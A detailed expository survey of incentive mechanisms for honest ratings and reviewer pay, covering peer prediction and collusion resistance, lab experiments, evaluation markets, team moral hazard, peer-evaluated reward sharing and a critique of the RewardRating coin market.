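Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, use linear programs to find the cheapest payments that resist various kinds of coalition. These payments are never negative, so, unlike in a self-funding mechanism, somebody other than the raters has to fund them.

Payments that deter fake accounts give one person's accounts the most in total when the number of positive reports matches the number of good experiences behind them. In most of 5,000 randomly generated settings, such payments existed even when one person controlled every account but one, provided the remaining report was honest. A balanced mechanism cannot deter that coalition. The cost of the payments rises steadily until the coalition includes half the raters, then exponentially.

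Colluders are easier to discourage individually when they cannot share money. Jurca and Faltings show that honesty can be each colluder's best choice whatever her partners do, as long as the raters outside the coalition are honest and the coalition includes no more than half of all raters. In their example of a plumber who does good work three-quarters of the time, protecting four reports against a coalition of two raises the cost from about 1.15 to 1.25 dollars per report. In their simulations, the cost began to rise exponentially once the coalition exceeded a third of the raters, a share they consider the practical limit.

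If all the raters may collude, the outcome depends on whether they can agree to file different reports. With four customers of the plumber, Jurca and Faltings pay 6.29 dollars for a positive report when exactly two of the other three are positive, and 12.37 dollars for a negative report when exactly one of the other three is positive. Other combinations earn nothing or a token amount. Honest customers average 1.82 dollars, and four customers who all file the same report earn next to nothing. But if three agree to complain and one to praise, each of the three earns 12.37 dollars, and the fourth cannot do better by switching. Jurca and Faltings prove that every payment rule has some dishonest equilibrium of this kind. They recommend payments under which at least one member does worse than under honesty, as the fourth customer does here. This deters collusion only if the other three cannot compensate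 her.

A report from someone outside the group is a stronger defense than any of these. The center can send a trusted reviewer to the restaurant and score each diner's report against the reviewer's. No diner's report then affects another's score, as with people forecasting the weather. The center can pay each diner her own score minus the average of the others' scores, so the payments sum to zero. A diner who invents her report expects to lose money unless everyone else invents theirs too. Someone still has to pay the reviewer, but the center need not send one every time. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao et al.) considers a center that occasionally rewards agreement with a trusted evaluation and otherwise pays a flat amount. It finds that this gives stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction mechanisms while using fewer trusted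 evaluations.

### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Other researchers accept that dishonest equilibria exist and try to make them pay less than honest reporting. Jurca and Faltings note that even excellent plumbers sometimes do poor work, so honest customers' reports don't always agree. If the center compares a report with at least four others and pays the most for matching all but one of them, total agreement earns less than the near-agreement that honest customers produce.

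*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* gets a similar result by choosing the scoring rule carefully and adjusting the payments slightly. Honest reporting then pays raters more than any other equilibrium, including those in which they randomize. The result applies when there are two signals that are not equally common, and the center must know the probabilities.

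*Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) presents mechanisms that do not require the center to know anything in advance. In one of them, Alice predicts what Chloe will report, sees Bob's report and predicts again. Bob earns the amount by which her logarithmic score improves. If all three have eaten at the restaurant and are honest, Bob earns about 0.012 on average. If everyone always reports h, Alice's first prediction is already perfect, so Bob earns nothing. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty gives the group a higher total payment than any other equilibrium, except those in which people only relabel their answers, for example by swapping h and l.

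This advantage disappears if payments balance exactly within the group, because the group's total payment is then zero in every equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* mentions an earlier mechanism whose zero-sum payments make all equilibria pay equally.

A center could keep some of the advantage by having separate groups fund each other. If the diners at each of two restaurants pay the rewards earned at the other, the budget balances across the two, and a group that always reports h out of laziness earns nothing while still paying for the other group's honest reports. But a group that carefully invents varied, related reports would still earn as much as an honest one, as the argument about two halves implies.

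### What people did in experiments

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment to test whether people settle on honesty under peer prediction. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and told them a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each child secretly receives one candy, either an M&M's or a gummy bear. The probability of an M&M's is 0.2 at a type A house and 0.7 at a type B house. A clown then asks each child which candy she got and pays her according to everyone's claims.

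Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. Players could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player received $1 plus her average payment per round, which was between $0.10 and $1.50. The main experiment had 1,988 players in 861 games.

| Payment rule | Honest play pays, on average | Coordinated claims pay | Games that ended in coordinated claims | Games that ended in honest play |
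|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match one other player, more for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 (all M&M's) or $1.20 (all gummy bears) | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Match one other player, same for both | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, identical claims unstable | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | Under 5% | None |
| Four players, identical claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

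In a fifth treatment, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, although lying would have cost them nothing. Under the first payment rule, only about 15 percent did.

Under the first two rules, players found the profitable lie without talking. When both candies paid the same, they tended to claim gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and some gave this reason in the exit survey. The four-player rules are more relevant to balanced payments, because both remove the profit from a lie that everyone tells. Under those rules, players mostly stopped coordinating but did not become honest. More than half of the players under the third rule seem to have claimed one candy or the other almost at random. Colluders in a ring win money from other players, which was impossible in this experiment because Gao and colleagues paid every group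 from outside.

The design also favored lying in some ways. The same people played together round after round and so learned to coordinate, which would be harder on a site that reshuffles its raters. Telling the truth took no effort, so players on flat pay had no reason to avoid it. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* adds that the players saw the payments but nobody told them that honesty was an equilibrium, as a real surveyor would have good reason to do.

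Experiments on the Bayesian truth serum have mostly tested the effect of telling people that honest answers will earn them the most, usually without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. In a study by Weaver and Prelec, people asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would donate said 77 percent on average. Those who also received this reassurance said 47 percent, and those whose donations were real gave 44 percent. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 81 percent of students said they would vote for a donation in a hypothetical ballot, 66 percent did so after the reassurance, and 40 percent did when the money was real. The effect does not depend on the payment formula, since people would respond the same way if the researchers never computed a score.

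There is less evidence about the formulas themselves. In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec gave no reassurance and showed people their Bayesian truth serum scores after each question about which names they recognized. People claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on. The peer truth serum, a later relative of peer prediction that uses several questions, slightly but significantly improved peer grading in a real class and self-reports by online workers. Participants in both peer truth serum studies were told only its basic features.

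Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people. Participants rewarded for matching a reference group were about as accurate as those paid by a proper scoring rule, and more accurate than those paid a flat fee. But the reference group consisted of expert forecasters who were scored on actual outcomes, so the participants had no partners to collude with. Lehmann suspects that skilled forecasters who had to predict one another might be better at colluding.

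## Sharing revenue among reviewers

Payments among raters only move money around the group, so they cannot cover the effort of reviewing. But a review that takes one person ten minutes may save many others from a bad restaurant meal, and those readers could pay for it. *The Market for Evaluations* (Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 1999) works out how later buyers can pay those who try a product first.

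### Later customers pay earlier ones

In the model, each person gains from a product she likes and loses on one she doesn't. Anyone who tries the product tells everyone else whether she liked it. People are therefore tempted to wait, because whoever goes first gives up the chance to learn from others.

Avery and colleagues use three two-person examples to show what goes wrong without payments. In each, the product is equally likely to be good or bad and the two people have the same taste, so one person's trial is enough to show the other whether the product is good.

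| A's gain or loss | B's gain or loss | Without payments | Best for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −12 | +10 or −12 | Nobody tries the product (expected total 0) | One goes first (4) |
| +10 or −12 | +40 or −20 | B goes first (15) | A goes first (19) |
| +12 or −10 | +12 or −10 | Each holds out for the other to go first (2) | One goes first at once (7) |

In the second example, B is willing to go first, since he expects to gain 10. But he would gain 20 by waiting for A's verdict, so he gives up 10 by going first, while A gives up only 6. Avery and colleagues compare A to a king's taster. If a broker offers 7 to whoever goes first, A expects 6 from accepting and 5 from waiting, so she accepts. B expects 17 from accepting and 20 from waiting, so he waits. The broker makes both the same offer and needs to know only which values exist in the group, not who has which.

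In a larger group, the broker calculates the best number of early reviewers. It then sets the payment so that, among the remaining people, the one who would give up least by reviewing early is indifferent between doing so and waiting.

The best number of reviewers can also depend on what the first reviewers report. Suppose that A and B each gain 12 from a good product and lose 24 on a bad one, while C gains or loses 1,000. The product is good with probability two-thirds, and each person judges it correctly three-quarters of the time. A should go first, at an expected loss of 3. If she likes the product, C should buy it immediately. If she doesn't, B should try it too, at an expected loss of 7.8, and C should buy only if B likes it. This plan costs A and B a total of about 6 on average and raises C's expected gain from 167 to 240.

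Without payments, lasting mistakes tend to be about good products. If the first few reviews of a good product are bad, nobody else tries it, so nobody corrects those reviews. A bad product with good early reviews keeps attracting buyers, who soon find out that it is bad.

Avery and colleagues assume that reviewers are honest. The broker pays a reviewer the same amount whatever she reports, so honesty is only weakly incentive compatible, as it is under a flat fee. Even a small stake in the outcome can give her a reason to lie, for example if she doesn't want her favorite restaurant to become crowded. The model also leaves out her choice of how carefully to judge the product. Avery and colleagues considered paying reviewers for agreeing with one another, but expected this to encourage collusion and discourage unusual opinions. They suggested that a center might reward agreement but punish everyone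 when agreement far exceeded what chance would produce.

### Two properties out of three

Avery and colleagues want the broker to bring about the best order and number of reviews while meeting three further conditions: the payments balance, people who do the same thing pay or receive the same price, and nobody who knows her own values expects to lose by taking part. They prove that a broker can guarantee any two of these conditions, but not all three.

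Their counterexample has three people. It is best for A to go first, which costs her 7 and brings benefits of 5 to B and 3 to C. The total benefit is 8, so the review is worth having. C will pay at most 3, and if B has to pay the same price, the broker collects at most 6, which is not enough to pay A.

Dropping any one of the conditions solves the problem:

| Condition dropped | Payments | Net gain of A, B and C |
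|---|---|---|
| Budget balance | B and C pay 3 each, a sponsor adds 1, and A receives 7 | 0, +2, 0 |
| Voluntary participation | All three pay 3.50 in advance, and A receives 10.50 | 0, +1.50, −0.50 |
| Same price for the same action | B pays 4.50, C pays 2.50, and A receives 7 | 0, +0.50, +0.50 |

The advance payment works as a subscription. Someone who doesn't yet know which of the three positions she will be in expects to gain 0.33, so she joins. If she later learns that she is in C's position, she would rather not have joined, so participation is voluntary ex ante but not interim.

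To charge B more than C, the broker must know which is which, because B would gain by posing as C. Avery and colleagues mention, not very seriously, that a broker who knows the set of values in the group could make people reveal their own by threatening to cancel everything unless the reported values match that set.

A single price can also fail when some reviewers are better than others. If experts ask for more money because they have more at stake, a payment large enough to attract one expert also attracts every novice. The broker then needs a separate price for each class of reviewer and has to know each reviewer's class.

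The three conditions do not always conflict. Deck and Wilson (2005), in *Auction Markets for Evaluations*, tested groups of four in a laboratory. Each person could buy a fictitious product that was equally likely to be good or bad, or take 24 for doing something else. Everyone expected to lose 10 by going first, but they had different amounts to gain from someone else's trial:

| Person | Value if good | Value if bad | Expected value if someone else goes first |
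|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | −340 | 172 |
| 2 | 220 | −240 | 122 |
| 3 and 4 | 100 | −120 | 62 |

The group earns 96 if nobody goes first and expects 346 if person 3 or 4 does. Paying the first reviewer 54, with 18 from each of the other three, meets all three conditions. Whether person 3 or 4 goes first, they each expect 44, person 2 expects 104 and person 1 expects 154, all more than 24.

No broker in the experiment knew these values, so people bid for the job of reviewer. In one format, each person named the lowest payment she would accept. The lowest bidder went first and received the average of the two lowest bids, which the others paid in equal parts. Deck and Wilson compared four auction formats and found that all raised the group's earnings and led to similar prices. Without an auction, people provided too few trials, though many more than the theory predicted. The experiment did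 not test honesty, because everyone learned the product's true quality as soon as one person tried it.

Some of Avery and colleagues' payment schemes also rely on being able to withhold reviews from people who don't pay.

### Equal shares

The broker in this model knows enough about people's values to calculate what a review is worth. The operator of a typical site knows only how much money has come in from subscriptions or advertising, so the operator might simply share that money among the reviewers.

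Suppose ten reviewers split a guide's revenue equally. A careful review adds 12 dollars to the revenue and takes effort that its writer values at 2 dollars. A careless review adds nothing and takes no effort. If all ten are careful, the guide earns 120 dollars and each reviewer is 10 dollars better off after effort. But each reviewer receives only 1.20 of the 12 dollars that her own careful review brings in, so she gains 80 cents by being careless. If they all reason this way, the guide earns nothing. Equal shares cover the effort of a careful review only in groups of six or fewer, where each reviewer's share of the 12 dollars is at least 2 dollars.

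*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that any team whose members share everything they produce has this problem. Splitting revenue unequally among the ten reviewers does not help if the site sees only the total. When revenue falls from 120 to 108 dollars, the site knows that someone was careless but not who. To discourage carelessness in all ten, it has to cut every share by at least 2 dollars, or at least 20 dollars in all. Revenue has fallen by only 12 dollars, so at least 8 dollars has to go to someone other than the reviewers.

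Border (2004), in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a proof for the case where each person can vary her effort gradually. At the most efficient level, the last dollar's worth of effort adds one dollar to revenue. A member who does slightly less therefore saves about as much effort, in dollars, as the team loses in revenue. To deter her, her share has to fall by the whole loss. Nobody can tell who did less, so everyone else's share has to fall by the same amount. With n members, the shares have to fall by n times the loss in total, which is impossible for any n above one because the revenue being shared falls by the loss only once.

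The problem disappears if the team does not have to pay out all its revenue. The guide's owner could promise each reviewer 3 dollars if revenue reaches 120 and nothing otherwise. A careless reviewer would then save 2 dollars and lose 3. Holmstrom concluded that firms with an outside owner have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members, because the owner can run a scheme that does not balance. But under this scheme, a reviewer who expects the others to be careless does best to be careless too. The owner also gains when the target is narrowly missed, since she keeps 108 dollars instead of 90.

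Two later papers find exceptions. Rasmusen (1987) shows that a balanced contract can induce efficient effort if team members are risk-averse, because every member can fear a lottery over who bears a loss, even though the payments still balance. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a balanced split can also work if the team bases shares on a ranking of its members by effort, even an imprecise one.

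Equal shares do little to encourage honest reports either. A reviewer's report affects her share only by changing the guide's revenue. This gives her a weak incentive to write a useful report if readers pay for good advice, but a weak incentive to praise the products if the site earns a commission on sales.

### Shares in proportion to scores

A site that scores each reviewer can divide the pool in proportion to the scores. This seems fair and always pays out exactly what came in, but it distorts reports even when the score is a proper scoring rule.

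Take two forecasters who share 100 dollars. The center scores each with the quadratic rule, which subtracts the square of the forecast's error from 1. The first believes the event is 80 percent likely. Her rival already knows the answer and always scores 1. If the first forecaster scores s, her fraction of the pool is

s/(s + 1).

Each extra point of score is worth less than the one before, because it also raises the total that the center divides by. Raising her score from 0.36 to 0.46 brings her 5.04 dollars, but raising it from 0.86 to 0.96 brings her only 2.74. She therefore has a reason to give up some of a high score to improve a low one. If she reports 80 percent, she scores 0.96 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't. If she reports 71 percent, the scores are 0.92 and 0.50. The lower report reduces her expected score but raises her expected payment, which is highest at a report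 of about 71 percent.

| Rule for sharing 100 dollars | Expected payment for reporting 80% | Expected payment for reporting 71% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Proportional to score | 44.48 | 44.87 |
| Equal shares plus a score difference | 42.00 | 41.60 |

The distortion shrinks as the group grows. With nine rivals who all score 1, the best report is 78 percent. In a small group where reviewers are scored on one another's reports, a reviewer can also increase her share by filing a report that lowers someone else's score.

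### Equal shares plus a score difference

The last rule in the table restores honesty by adding an equal share of the pool to payments that already balance:

pool/n + α × (own score − comparison score).

For the two forecasters, the comparison score is the rival's. With a multiplier α of 50, each receives 50 dollars plus 50 times their own score minus the rival's. When the center scores reviewers on one another's reports, the comparison score is the one each reviewer settles in the ring. The revenue replaces the sponsor's fixed sum in the formula of Goel and colleagues, so the incentive to be honest is unchanged.

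The size of the pool limits the strength of this incentive. If reviewers pay nothing in, nobody can lose more than her equal share. With scores between 0 and 1, α can be at most pool/n. Ten reviewers sharing 100 dollars can therefore each win or lose at most 10 dollars through their scores.

This limit is severe for the restaurant reviewers. The site must multiply the scores of three diners in a ring by about 41.5 to make a dollar's worth of attention worthwhile, and one of them can then lose 25.66 dollars. Each equal share must cover that loss, so the site needs a pool of 77 dollars to get three dollars' worth of effort. The cheapest payments from the linear program reduce the pool to 48.75 dollars, though they would cost only about 20 dollars on average if the site did not have to pay out a fixed total. A pool of three dollars would cover the effort, but it could support a multiplier of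 only about 1.6, and attention would then raise a diner's expected payment by four cents.

The equal share also rewards people who make no effort. When the ring shares 77 dollars of revenue, three diners who all report h without paying attention collect 25.66 dollars each. Somebody who controls two of the three accounts collects two of the three shares without visiting the restaurant. A site that uses this rule therefore has to decide who may join before it divides the revenue.

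### Letting contributors judge one another

Revenue from readers could also be shared according to the quality of each contribution, if somebody could judge it. The other contributors are often best placed to do so, but each wants a larger share for herself.

de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, ask each person only how much the others deserve relative to one another. A person's report has no effect on her own share. They also require that if some division of the money agrees with everybody's report, the center uses that division.

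With three people, only one rule meets both requirements. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have written a guide together and have one dollar to divide. Ann's share is

1/(1 + c + b),

where c is Ben's opinion of how much Cara deserves for each cent that Ann deserves, and b is Cara's opinion of how much Ben deserves for each cent that Ann deserves. If Ben and Cara each think the other deserves half as much as Ann, she gets 1/(1 + ½ + ½), or 50 cents. No other formula is possible, because Ann could always make a report that agrees with both of theirs. The center would then have to give her this share, and since her report cannot affect her share, it has to give her the same amount whatever she reports.

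The rule pays out the whole dollar only when the three reports are consistent. Suppose Ann thinks Ben deserves twice as much as Cara, Ben thinks Cara deserves twice as much as Ann, and Cara thinks Ann deserves twice as much as Ben. Each of them then gets 1/(1 + 2 + ½), or 28.6 cents, and 14 cents are left over. If they disagree by a factor of ten instead of two, 73 cents are left over. Returning this money to the three would let their reports affect their own shares. De Clippel and colleagues point out that the waste at least gives people who can talk beforehand a reason to agree.

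With four or more people, the center can pay out everything. Suppose Dan joins the group.

1. The center divides the dollar into four quarters and assigns one to each person.
2. For Ann's quarter, it ignores Ann's opinions and uses the other reports to calculate shares for Ben, Cara and Dan. It leaves out each person's own report when it calculates that person's share.
3. Ann gets whatever remains of the quarter.
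4. The center does the same with the other three quarters.

Ann's report affects neither the leftovers she collects nor her shares of the other quarters. As with the ring, the center can balance the budget exactly because it gives each surplus to someone whose report did not affect it. When several people compare the same pair, the center combines their opinions, for instance by taking the geometric mean.

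Truthful reporting is weakly dominant under this rule, but only because a contributor's report has no effect on their own reward. Contributors therefore have no financial reason to read each other's work, and two friends can praise each other without reducing their own rewards. Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, try to replace this indifference with a strict incentive to report truthfully.

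Each person rates the others on a scale from 1 to M and predicts how the rest of the group will rate them. The center rescales each person's ratings to add up to the whole reward, which removes the advantage of giving everybody else the lowest mark. A contributor's share is the total of the rescaled ratings she received, divided by the number of people, plus α times her average score under the Bayesian truth serum.

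In their example, six people divide a reward of 1,000 on a two-point scale with α = 100. Based on ratings alone, F would receive 191.80 and C 170.30. F's truth serum score is −0.21 and C's is 0.09, so F receives 170.80 and C 179.30.

Honesty is now a strict Bayes–Nash equilibrium, but the truth serum needs a large group. Carvalho and Larson suggest that M should be at most the square root of n − 2, so a ten-point scale needs at least 102 people. They also adjust the formula slightly to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so the budget balances only approximately. In simulations, total payments exceeded a reward of 1,000 by at most a few hundredths.

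*Sharing Rewards Among Strangers Based on Peer Evaluations* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) presents their next version, which works with four people and doesn't ask for predictions. The center puts each contributor's raters in a secret random circle, compares each rating with the next person's, and scores a match higher than a mismatch. It then balances the scores with a version of Goel and colleagues' technique, so it pays out exactly the reward.

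Paying for agreement led the unlucky diner to lie, but here it rewards honesty because the contributors are assumed to be strangers who, before the work begins, consider every mark equally likely for everyone. A rater who would give a piece of work 7 out of 10 then thinks the next person will also give it a 7 with probability 2/11, and any other particular mark with probability 1/11, so her own mark is her best guess of the next person's. The argument would fail if everybody knew that most contributors get an 8, because a rater who thought the work deserved a 3 might then do better to report 8.

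Carvalho and Larson work through an example with four people, 100 dollars and α = 50:

| Person | Share from ratings alone | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26.86 | 23.81 |
| B | 11.27 | 8.22 |
| C | 36.38 | 39.43 |
| D | 25.49 | 28.54 |

A lost about 3 dollars because A gave C a 9, while B and D both gave C a 10. D gained about 3 dollars because D and C both gave A a 7. To soften such results, Carvalho and Larson propose comparing each rating with ratings from several people, or using a scoring rule that gives partial credit for close ratings.

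Honesty is strictly best for any α above zero, but the incentive can be tiny. To guarantee that nobody's share is negative, α can be at most the reward divided by 2n, or 12.5 in this example. At that maximum, an honest rating earns on average only about 7 cents more than a false one, out of a pool of 100 dollars, which is probably too little to compensate a reviewer for reading a colleague's work carefully.

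A larger α would also make it less profitable for two people to give each other top marks. The value that Carvalho and Larson prove sufficient to deter every such pair is (M + 1)³ times the limit for avoiding negative shares, which is 1,331 times on a ten-point scale. Both figures allow for the worst case, so they also simulated 100 people sharing a reward of 100:

| α | Average loss to a pair that trades top marks | Average number of people with negative shares |
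|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.01 (a gain) | 0 |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 15.6 |

Once trading marks clearly loses money, about 6% of people owe money to the group that was supposed to pay them.

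## RewardRating, a market in star ratings

Sharing revenue works only if readers or advertisers bring some in. A site without such income could charge people to rate and pass the money to earlier raters whose opinions later raters share. *RewardRating* (Vakilinia, Faizian and Khalili, 2021) proposes a market of this kind, in which people rate a business by buying coins. The version published in the journal *Games* (Vakilinia, Faizian and Khalili, 2022) keeps the same rules but makes a weaker claim about honesty and adds a warning about where the money comes from.

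RewardRating is meant to deter fake ratings, such as five stars that a restaurant owner gives himself or one star that he gives a rival. Fakes are hard to detect because honest customers can disagree completely. One gives five stars for the food and another gives one star for the broken air conditioning. Vakilinia and colleagues therefore aim to make fake ratings expensive and honest ones profitable, instead of trying to detect fakes.

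### Coins, fees and shares

A rater buys a coin that represents the number of stars she wants to give. The coin costs α, and the site will buy it back at any time for a lower price β. The difference, γ = α − β, is a fee. The design is inspired by the stock market, but both prices are fixed, so a coin never gains value and its holder can profit only from the fees that later raters pay.

The business's score is the average rating of all the coins that people currently hold. Anyone who buys three coins counts three times, and anyone who sells her coin withdraws her rating.

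When someone buys a new coin, the site compares it with the current average and shares the fee accordingly:

1. If the new coin is above the average, the fee goes to people who hold coins above the average.
2. If it is below the average, the fee goes to people who hold coins below the average.
3. If it equals the average, everyone who holds a coin gets a share.

The reasoning is that fake ratings pull the average away from its honest level. Honest raters who come later will then mostly buy coins on the other side of the average, and their fees will go to earlier honest raters instead of the faker.

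Holders whose coins are closer to the new one get more. If someone buys a j-star coin, each eligible w-star coin has the weight

f(w, j) = 2^−(|w − j| + 1),

which is 0.5 for a coin with the same rating, 0.25 for one a star away and 0.125 for one two stars away. Each coin's share of the fee is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible coins. Vakilinia and colleagues also suggest the weight 1/(2 + |w − j|), which falls more slowly with distance.

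In the paper's example, a coin costs $2 and sells back for $1, so the fee is $1. A restaurant has four one-star coins, four two-star coins, two three-star coins, one four-star coin and no five-star coins. The 11 ratings add up to 22, an average of 2.00. The owner then buys a five-star coin, and an honest customer who expects the average to fall buys a two-star coin.

| Purchase | Eligible coins | Weight of each | Share of each | Average afterwards |
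|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars, by the owner | One four-star | 0.25 | $0.50 | 27/12 = 2.25 |
| | Two three-star | 0.125 | $0.25 | |
| Two stars, by a customer | Four two-star | 0.5 | $0.16 | 29/13 = 2.23 |
| | Four one-star | 0.25 | $0.08 | |

In the preprint, the two-star coin receives the 25 cents, which the journal version corrects to the three-star coin. With the flatter weights, the four-star coin would receive 40 cents from the owner's fee and each three-star coin would receive 30 cents.

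The site rounds each share down to the cent and keeps the remainder. From the customer's $1 fee it pays out four times 16 cents and four times 8 cents, or 96 cents, which leaves 4 cents rather than the 2 cents stated in both versions of the paper.

### The proof that the budget balances

The site sets aside β from every sale, so it always has enough money to buy back every coin. It splits each fee among the eligible coins in proportion to their weights, so the shares add up to exactly one fee whatever coins people hold. The budget therefore balances ex post, without any assumption about how people behave.

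The formula breaks down if nobody holds an eligible coin, because the total weight is then zero. This happens when every coin has the same rating and someone buys a different one. Once people hold at least two different ratings, the average lies between the highest and the lowest, so there is always a holder on each side. Vakilinia and colleagues give the fee on a restaurant's first coin to the site's owner, since there is no earlier holder. They do not cover the first purchase of a different rating. Sending that fee to the site's owner as well would keep the books balanced.

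Rounding matters more on a popular restaurant's page than in the example. If more than 100 coins with equal weight share a one-dollar fee, each share is less than a cent and rounds down to zero. The budget still balances, but the site's owner keeps the whole fee and raters earn nothing. An operator would have to keep accounts in fractions of a cent to avoid this.

### The proof that honesty pays

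Vakilinia and colleagues divide raters into three types. Honest raters report their true opinion, attackers submit false ratings to move the average, and strategic raters do whatever earns the most. They call the mechanism incentive compatible if it rewards honest raters and raises the cost of attacks, and they argue that it does by considering each type of rater separately.

- Honest raters profit as long as other honest raters keep arriving, because they receive fees from people who agree with them.
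- Attackers have to buy coins. Once they have pushed the average up or down, most honest raters buy on the other side, and the attackers receive none of those fees.
- Strategic raters buy whichever coin will bring in the most. If that is the honest one, they rate honestly. If they expect more profit on the attackers' side, they join it, and then take a share of the fees that the attackers pay.

This does not show that honesty is anyone's best choice. Honest raters are honest by assumption, and strategic raters, the only ones who choose between honesty and lying for money, may still lie. The preprint nevertheless states without conditions that the mechanism is incentive compatible. The journal version adds the condition that honest users take part, and says that satisfying strategic users is not the goal. It also says that honest raters earn more if their ratings are close to those of most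 future raters, which is a reason to rate like the majority.

The missing step is to check whether a rater who cares only about money would be honest if everyone else were. In the restaurant example from the earlier sections, where each diner has a good or a bad meal, she might not be. Suppose the site sells one coin for good meals and one for bad, and the first diner has a bad meal. She receives the whole fee if the next diner buys the same coin and nothing otherwise, so she is again paid for agreement. If the next diner is honest, the good coin earns her 0.54 of a fee on average and the bad coin 0.46, so she buys the good one.

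Waiting longer does not help. She collects a whole fee from the first later diner who buys the same coin, half a fee from the second, a third from the third, and so on. If ten honest diners follow her, the good coin earns her 2.27 fees on average and the bad coin 2.07. She gains by lying even though everyone else is honest, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

Peer prediction removes this temptation, but the center that Miller and colleagues describe has to know the restaurant's probabilities. RewardRating works without them, but it cannot correct for the fact that good meals are common.

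### Guessing what the next rater will buy

Later raters face a slightly different problem, because they share each fee with everyone who already holds similar coins. After the two purchases in the paper's example, people hold four one-star coins, five two-star coins, two three-star coins, and one each of the four- and five-star coins. The next rater's earnings from the purchase after hers, in cents, are:

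| She buys | Next buyer picks 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 13.3 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 stars | 7.1 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 stars | 0 | 0 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 stars | 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 28.6 | 20.0 |
| 5 stars | 0 | 0 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

She earns the most by buying the same coin as the next buyer, so her own meal matters only if it changes what she expects that buyer to do. High ratings also pay more because fewer people hold them. Suppose she had a two-star meal and thinks the next buyer will pick two stars with probability 60 percent and five stars with probability 40 percent. A two-star coin then earns her 7.5 cents on average and a five-star coin 13.3 cents. Two stars is the better choice only if she is at least 73 percent sure that the next buyer will also pick two stars.

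This crowding effect can help when too many people have bought five-star coins, because low ratings then pay better and strategic raters have a reason to bring the average back toward what honest customers will say. But it can also lead a satisfied customer to leave a bad rating. Suppose everyone knows that a restaurant serves a good meal 85 percent of the time, and people hold 90 good coins and 10 bad ones. A new good coin would earn 0.85/91, or 0.9 percent, of the next buyer's fee. A new bad coin would earn 0.15/11, or 1.4 percent, so it pays more even if the diner had a good meal.

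A short online note, *mechanism approach to improve rating systems*, praises the idea but compares buying a two-star and a four-star coin with buying two three-star coins. Both purchases move the average in the same way. In the restaurant above, they also earn the same if the next buyer picks four stars (28.6 cents) or five stars (20 cents). If the next buyer picks one or two stars, the mixed pair earns something and the three-star coins earn nothing. The three-star coins earn more only if the next buyer also picks three stars (42 cents against 15). A rater who thinks the restaurant deserves three stars may therefore earn more by buying the mixed pair than by reporting honestly.

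There is also an equilibrium in which ratings carry no information. If everyone buys five stars, a rater who buys anything else receives no fees. *TrueReview* (2016), a proposal in which reviewers rate a scientific paper in turn, has the same weakness, and it acknowledges that its incentives do not make honesty a dominant strategy. Reviewers could all give every paper the same rating, or agree to review a paper as if it were a different one, and the ratings would not reveal it. In RewardRating, raters who all buy the same coin lose only the first fee to the site's owner. Honest raters who disagree also lose the fee on the first different rating, so as a group they do slightly worse.

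Other market designs come closer to rewarding honest reports. Lehmann describes the Bayesian Market, which Baillon proposed in 2017. The center sets a price, and respondents buy or sell an asset whose value is the share of respondents who buy it. For the restaurant, the center could set a price of 63 cents. A diner who had a good meal expects 71 percent of the others to buy, so she buys. A diner who had a bad meal expects 54 percent to buy, so she sells. Unlike RewardRating's fixed prices, this price takes into account how common good meals are, but the center has to choose it well and loses money on the trades, about 8 cents per diner in this example. There is little evidence that the design works on people. In one study that Lehmann reviews, a Bayesian Market made respondents no more truthful than simply asking them.

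Pay also depends on later reports in Srinivasan's self-resolving market, and its proof of honesty specifies what each participant knows. The proof has to rule out attempts to mislead the final forecaster. It also has to deal with forecasters whose reports the final forecaster cannot see, since they might shade those reports toward what everyone believed at the start. Vakilinia and colleagues do not model what raters know or believe. Their raters see all earlier coins, and each earns money from whoever buys next, so an early purchase can influence the purchases that pay for it.

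### What a fake rating costs

Both versions of the paper include a calculation of how much an attacker must spend. An honest average of 1 is held by N coins, which means that all of them are one-star coins, and the attacker buys five-star coins. If he buys k of them, the average becomes (N + 5k)/(N + k). Setting this equal to a target s gives

k = N(s − 1)/(5 − s).

| Target average | Fake coins if N = 100 | Fake coins if N = 200 | Fake coins if N = 500 |
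|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 67 | 167 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 4 | 300 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 4.5 | 700 | 1,400 | 3,500 |
| 4.9 | 3,900 | 7,800 | 19,500 |

The cost rises steeply with the target average. Vakilinia and colleagues call this growth exponential, but exponential growth would multiply the cost by the same factor for every equal step in the average. The number of coins triples when the target goes from 2 to 3 and again from 3 to 4, then rises without limit as the target approaches 5, which no number of coins can reach. Doubling the number of honest ratings only doubles the cost.

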